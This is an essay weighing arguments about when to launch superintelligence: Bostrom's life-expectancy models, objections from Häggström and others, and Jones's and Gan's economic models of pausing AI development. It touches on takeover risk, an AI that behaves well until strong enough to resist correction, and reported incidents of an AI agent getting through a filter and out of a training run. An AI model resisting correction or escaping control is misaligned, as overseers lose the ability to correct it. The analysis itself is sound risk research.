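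This is a good answer to anyone who argues from the average success of past technologies, since those averages come from bets that people survived even when they lost. It doesn't show how much risk is too much. Alexander's illustration uses even odds, but with a 1% risk each time, humanity would have a 90% chance of surviving all ten bets. Read strictly, the Kelly rule rules out any bet with even the slightest chance of losing everything, however large the prize. Alexander doesn't go that far. He accepts that the first vaccination had a minute chance of killing everyone, and he finds a future in which nobody ever builds AI depressing. So he needs a limit somewhere between that minute chance and even odds, which the Kelly rule can't provide.

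In *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), Nassim Taleb, Rupert Read and colleagues argue for strict precaution only where harm could spread across the world and become total. They would leave ordinary, local dangers to the usual weighing of costs and benefits. Their main reason is that small risks of ruin add up. Someone who takes a 0.1% risk of death 1,000 times has a 63% chance of dying, and the gains from the risks they survived can't make up for that. They exclude nuclear power from their principle because even a terrible accident would stay in one region.

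Some advocates of the principle that a risk of ruin outweighs any benefit have applied it to genetically modified crops, arguing that altered genes can spread through ecosystems everywhere, though few biologists would consider these crops a threat to all life. Such a principle gives great power to whoever decides which kinds of ruin are possible. The argument that small risks add up to likely ruin also assumes that the risk recurs. It applies to AI if every more capable model is a new gamble, but much less if the danger comes only once, when AI first overtakes people.

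A gambler who follows the Kelly criterion reduces the size of the bet, and developers try to limit their risk similarly by training a model in isolation and releasing it in stages. This works for faults that appear early. The agent that got through OpenAI's filter in September reached a chatbot, and the loss was about two weeks of work. Limiting risk this way wouldn't work for an AI that behaved well until it was strong enough to resist correction, because each small step would go well until one put everything at risk.

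## Lives lost by waiting for superintelligence, and lives risked by not waiting

Alexander's gambler can stop betting and keep the money, but people can't keep their lives just by not building superintelligence. Without a medical revolution, nearly everyone alive today will be dead within a century. Bostrom (2026) starts from this fact in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette. Someone with severe heart disease runs a small risk of dying every day, and the risk adds up. Surgery might kill the patient at once, but it might also give them many healthy years.

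About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom expects that an aligned superintelligence, one that pursues the goals its makers intended, could cure diseases and reverse ageing, and so save most of the people who would otherwise die. His calculation takes a person-affecting view, in which outcomes matter only for how they affect people who already exist or will exist whatever we decide. He leaves the interests of possible future generations for later work.

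### Now or never

In the simplest model, humanity either launches superintelligence today or never does. Let *x* be the chance that launching kills everyone at once, *L*₀ the average number of years people have left without superintelligence, and *L*₁ the number they have left if the launch succeeds. Launching gives people (1 − *x*) × *L*₁ years on average, which is more than *L*₀ when

*x* < 1 − *L*₀/*L*₁.

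Bostrom sets *L*₀ at 40, because life expectancy worldwide is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. For *L*₁ he supposes that medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of such people die each year, and if that risk never rose with age, they would live roughly 1,400 more years on average (1/0.0007). The limit on *x* is then 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

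The arithmetic is right, and the exact length of the new lifespan hardly matters, since 500 years would still give a limit of 92%. But the result depends on ending ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. It would rise to 67% if those 60 years were twice as good as life is now.

The 97% figure is based on average life expectancy. At that level of risk, everyone would almost certainly die immediately, but a 3% chance of living for 1,400 years would offset this in the average. Bostrom has since said that he meant only to show that life expectancy would rise, not that such a risk would be acceptable.

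### The best date

Safety research may lower the risk if the launch is delayed. In Bostrom's model, 2.5% of people die during a year of waiting. If the risk is 20%, four in five of them would have survived an immediate launch, so the delay deprives about 2% of the population of a very long life. Waiting is worthwhile only if the year's research lowers the risk by at least about two percentage points.

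In general, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*),

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate now (1/40), *m*₁ is the death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400) and *r* is the rate at which research shrinks the risk. If the risk falls by 10% a year, *r* is about 0.105 and the launch point is a risk of 19%. The table gives the best wait for other cases.

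| Share of the risk removed each year | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1%** | None | None | None | 14 years |
| **10%** | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 14 years |
| **50%** | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| **90%** | 8 months | 15 months | 20 months | 23 months |

The longest waits are justified when safety research moves at a moderate pace or when the initial risk is very high. Waiting is pointless if research is very slow, unless the risk is extreme, and only a short wait is needed if research is very fast.

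Bostrom then adds three complications. Many people value benefits less the further off they are, and a discount rate of 3% a year shrinks the value of centuries of extra life much more than it shrinks the loss from dying soon. Life after a successful launch might be better as well as longer. Most people would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying on the spot, which suggests that each extra year is worth less than the one before. In Bostrom's main version, which is based on studies of how people value their health, a life twice as long is worth about 1.7 times as much. The next table adds these assumptions one at a time, for a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year.

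| Assumptions | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| **Every year of life counts equally** | 9.4 years | 19% |
| **Later years discounted at 3%** | 11.3 years | 15% |
| **Also, life after launch is twice as good** | 6.7 years | 25% |
| **Also, extra years have diminishing value** | 8.4 years | 21% |

None of these changes the answer by more than a few years in this case, but they can matter more in others. For example, if research removes only 1% of a 50% risk each year, discounting alone changes the advice from launching immediately to waiting 29 years.

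The assumed death rate makes a bigger difference. A rate of one in 40 each year would mean about 200 million deaths annually. The actual number is about 62 million (170,000 a day), or about 0.8% of the population, because most people are far from old age. The model therefore overestimates how many people die during a short delay. With a constant death rate of 0.8%, the best wait in the first row would be about 20 years instead of 9.4. The right figure is somewhere between the two, because the people alive today will die at a faster rate as they grow older.

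Bostrom also considers giving extra weight to the interests of people who are badly off. This moves the best launch date earlier, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose from a failed launch and less time to wait for a safer one. But this holds only if they would get the treatments, and he does not address most questions about who would benefit in the paper.

The effect also depends on who counts as badly off. Some people think anyone who reaches about 70 has had a full life and gains little from more years. In that case the young have the most to lose, and the best date moves much later. Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks extra years seem unattractive in old age due to illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining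 year for excellent health.

### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

In the models so far, a year of safety research is equally useful whenever it happens. Bostrom thinks researchers will learn fastest just after they have built a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then test the system itself and use it to help with the research. He divides the time after that point into weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fast progress, several years of slower progress, and a long period in which little improves.

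In many of his scenarios, the best policy is to get to that point quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying the system widely. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Hurrying is sometimes worth a lot. In one case, the system would normally be ready in five years, but the best launch date is 1.3 years away.

The length of the pause should depend on what researchers find. In another version of the model, nobody knows at first whether the risk is 1%, 99% or something in between, and each safety test fails with a probability equal to the current risk. The developers launch the system early if it keeps passing and hold it back if it keeps failing. Bostrom adds that this helps only if the people in charge are willing to change their plans in response to the results.

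Expected medical advances should also affect how long to wait for superintelligence. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years would carry about the same risk of dying as waiting less than ten years does now.

Bostrom warns that a badly made pause could do more harm than good. A pause that comes too early may achieve nothing and make people unwilling to try again. A government might exempt the military, which would shift the work towards weapons and away from public view. Cheating could turn an international ban into a source of conflict, and strict enforcement could help create a totalitarian state. A temporary halt might also become permanent, because each year could bring a new reason to delay the launch.

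He considers a voluntary pause by the leading developer relatively attractive, since it needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium could last longer but carries more of these dangers. A worldwide ban might avoid a military race, but it would be the hardest to undo. He is also open to a limited deal in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors verify compliance.

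Most of these dangers are plausible, but Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely any of them is, so the list can't show that a pause would do net harm. Competition could also make his own advice hard to follow. He notes that the leading developer, if there is one, is only a few months ahead, and the race models suggest that stopping is hard when a rival is close. Developers who hurry to build advanced AI might then be unable to slow down before fully deploying it.

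### People who don't exist yet

In 2003 Bostrom had reached a very different conclusion in *Astronomical Waste*. He argued that an advanced civilisation could spread through the galaxies around us, and that each second sooner it did so would allow at least a hundred trillion more happy lives. If those possible people count as much as people alive now, delay is an enormous loss.

But he concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than hurrying. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses only a minute fraction of the future's potential value, while extinction loses all of it. By this reasoning, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

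In the example where the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait depends heavily on whose lives count. On the person-affecting view, it was 9.4 years. If cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth ten million years of delay, another year of waiting is worthwhile as long as it lowers the risk by more than one in a billion, and humanity should wait about 170 years. That assumes nothing else could destroy humanity in the meantime. If there is also a 0.1% chance each year of extinction from another cause, and superintelligence would remove that risk, the best wait falls to about 38 years.

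The two papers agree that death is bad and that superintelligence could be wonderful or lethal. Their recommendations differ mainly because one counts only the interests of existing people, for whom a failed launch and a very long delay both end in death. Bostrom had already noted in the 2003 paper that such a person-affecting view gives more weight to speed. *Superintelligence 27*, part of a reading group's notes on his 2014 book, lists the same point.

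### Objections and replies

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the 2026 paper reckless. He accuses Bostrom of a "motte-and-bailey", in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim here is that the world should move quickly, and the modest one is that this follows from one ethical view, which Bostrom needn't hold.

This is partly fair. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* says that its analysis doesn't by itself support any policy, and Bostrom said in the online discussion of the paper that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct. He thinks the view may be part of a more complicated truth and so is worth working out separately. But the paper also says without qualification that surgery is the right comparison, and it offers a slogan for readers who want practical advice. Bostrom conceded in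 the discussion that people would probably quote the slogan without the caveats.

Häggström's objection about what people want is more damaging, because an argument based only on people alive today should still account for their wishes. He thinks an average person would find it absurd to accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. Others, including the AI researcher Jan Kulveit, object that the model leaves out existing people's concern for their children and for the survival of humanity.

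In the paper, Bostrom notes that people may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake or an earlier one for their grandparents' sake, and he thinks these wishes roughly cancel out. That leaves out the wish for humanity to continue after everyone now alive has died. One critic in the discussion said that almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if the whole world became infertile, even if everyone alive stayed happy. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on distant generations.

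A participant on Bostrom's side cited a study by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked in the simplest way. Many more did when the questions drew attention to the long-term consequences, and those who did not may still have thought it very bad.

A modest concern for humanity's future would change the result. If people were willing to give up 10% of their own life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely, they should wait nearly 20 years instead of 9.4 in the example with a 50% initial risk. The risk at launch would fall from 19% to about 6%.

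Häggström also objects that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. He thinks the developers of superintelligence should at least have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom answered a similar complaint by saying that a patient decides whether to have surgery, and an analysis of the risks can inform the decision whoever makes it. That answers the charge of ignoring the patient, but it doesn't explain who could consent for eight billion people who want different things. A surgical patient risks only their own life, while a 75-year-old who votes for an early launch also risks the lives of children with 70 years ahead of them. *nick bostrom optimal timing for superintelligence*, a short post about the paper, points out that Western politicians tend to be old and so have an extra reason to rush.

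Another objection is about how the gains and losses are distributed. Bostrom notes that the risk in his model could also represent the expected share of humanity that a launch kills. A reader inferred that, under the first model, it would be acceptable to kill slightly under 97% of people for certain so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Most people would find that monstrous, but anyone who cares at all about future generations should prefer it to a 97% chance that everyone dies, because the survivors could rebuild.

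Bostrom replied that choosing people at random and killing them may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the numbers are the same. He added that many people care about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. Both points are reasonable, but they also count against judging a launch by average life expectancy alone.

The post about the paper adds that some failures could be worse than death, such as permanent rule by a tyrant with an obedient superintelligence. If failure meant 1,400 years as bad as the 1,400 years after success would be good, the highest acceptable risk of failure would fall from 97% to 49%.

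According to the same post, the paper assumes that an aligned superintelligence would end ageing quickly. Bostrom expects clinical trials to delay the medical benefits of the systems that come just before superintelligence, and trials could also delay the benefits of superintelligence itself. But such a delay matters little in his model. Even if the treatments took 20 years to arrive after a successful launch, the limit on the risk would still be about 95%, and the best wait in the running example would hardly change. Whether the treatments arrive at all matters much more. If people could gain only 20 extra years of life, the best wait would double to nearly 20 years.

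Medicine might also lengthen lives without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that this would be a good reason to wait longer, and he works out what would happen if death rates fell sharply before launch. But he never estimates how likely such a fall is. This is a serious gap, because the surgery comparison assumes the patient will die without the operation.

### A check from economics

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones asks how long a society should run an AI that makes it richer but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. In his main example, AI raises consumption by 10% a year, the extinction risk is 1% a year, and a year of life is initially worth six times a year's consumption. The society should turn the AI off once that ratio reaches ten, which is the growth rate divided by the risk.

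How long the society should run the AI depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. If a 1% rise in income is worth the same to rich and poor, the society should run the AI for 40 years. It would face a 33% chance of dying out in that time, and would be 55 times richer if it survived. If extra income loses its value somewhat faster, as many economists believe, the society should stop after four and a half years, when the total risk of dying out would be about 4%.

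Jones found that people should accept much more risk if AI also lowers ordinary death rates. A person who is already rich gains little from another doubling of income, but extra years of life are the same kind of benefit that extinction would take away. This supports Bostrom's reasoning but shows that it depends on AI greatly extending lives. Someone who expects AI to bring prosperity without much longer lives has no reason to accept anything like the risks in his tables.

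Jones's planner also knows the yearly risk and can stop at any time. Neither is true of a society that is racing to build superintelligence and disagrees about whether it is dangerous.

### What a month of pause is worth

In Bostrom's models, all the danger comes at launch. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) treats AI as dangerous throughout its development, because a company can lose control of a model while training it or using it internally. This earlier danger changes the best time to pause.

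Gan, an economist, models the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that beats top human experts at nearly everything. If development runs at full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance that humans irreversibly lose control. Both figures come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Three-quarters of the risk falls in the last three months, when the AI systems are most capable.

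A month of pause has two effects. Safety researchers learn something that makes every later model less dangerous, but people also spend another month exposed to the current model. With *m* for the protection gained in a month, *A* for the total hazard still to come and *w* for the monthly hazard of the current model, the value of a month's pause is

*m* × *A* − *w*.

At the start, *m* is 0.086, *A* is 1.386 and *w* is only 0.002, so the value is 0.117 in cumulative hazard, which is the sum of the monthly hazards. A cumulative hazard of *H* means a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−*H*), so the first month of pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by about three percentage points. Later months are worth less, because by then the current model is more dangerous and less of the danger is still ahead.

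| What happens to computing power during the pause | Month after which pausing adds to the risk |
|---|---|
| **All of it serves customers** | 14.8 |
| **Safety research keeps its usual 5%** | 15.9 |
| **Safety research also gets the 50% that had gone to building stronger models** | 16.7 |

Moving the computing power to safety research more than doubles the value of the first month, to 0.255, or about 6.5 percentage points. The computing power for safety research rises elevenfold, but the value rises less because Gan assumes diminishing returns and assumes that half of what a company learns about safety needs no dedicated computing power. If the company pauses for 12 months at the start, does this extra research, and then resumes its original pace, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 15%.

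These results seem to contradict Bostrom's advice to hurry first and pause late. Gan tests Bostrom's idea that stronger models make safety research more productive, and finds that even if productivity triples over the 18 months, it is still best to pause at the beginning. The best time to start the pause moves to month 9.2 only if half of what researchers learn early also becomes useless for later models. The later pause then lowers the risk by 48 percentage points instead of 45.

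The disagreement is mostly about when a system becomes dangerous. If a finished system is safe in the laboratory, a company can stop at the last moment and study it. In Gan's scenario, the last model is so dangerous that a month at its final level of hazard would carry about a 70% chance of catastrophe. The AI agent that got out of an OpenAI training run in September 2026 caused little harm, but it shows that a system can cause trouble before launch.

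Customers also lose from a pause. Gan calculates the cheapest policy of a particular kind that keeps the monthly hazard under a fixed ceiling and delays no stage of progress by more than a year. The policy devotes seven and a half months entirely to safety research, then follows the original path while keeping 40% of computing power on safety. Customers lose about half the value of AI services over two years but only 4.1% over five. These figures exclude patients who die while waiting for a cure.

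Bostrom's reasoning gives a way to estimate the deaths caused by waiting. Suppose superintelligence would save everyone alive if it went well and kill everyone if it went badly, with a 5% risk of going badly. At today's death rate, a year's pause would be worth it for people alive now if it cut that risk by about 15%, to about 4.25%. In Gan's scenario, safety researchers achieve a proportional cut of that size in two months. But Gan set the researchers' productivity so that a year's pause would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, which is another of the AI Futures Project's judgments. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the risk.
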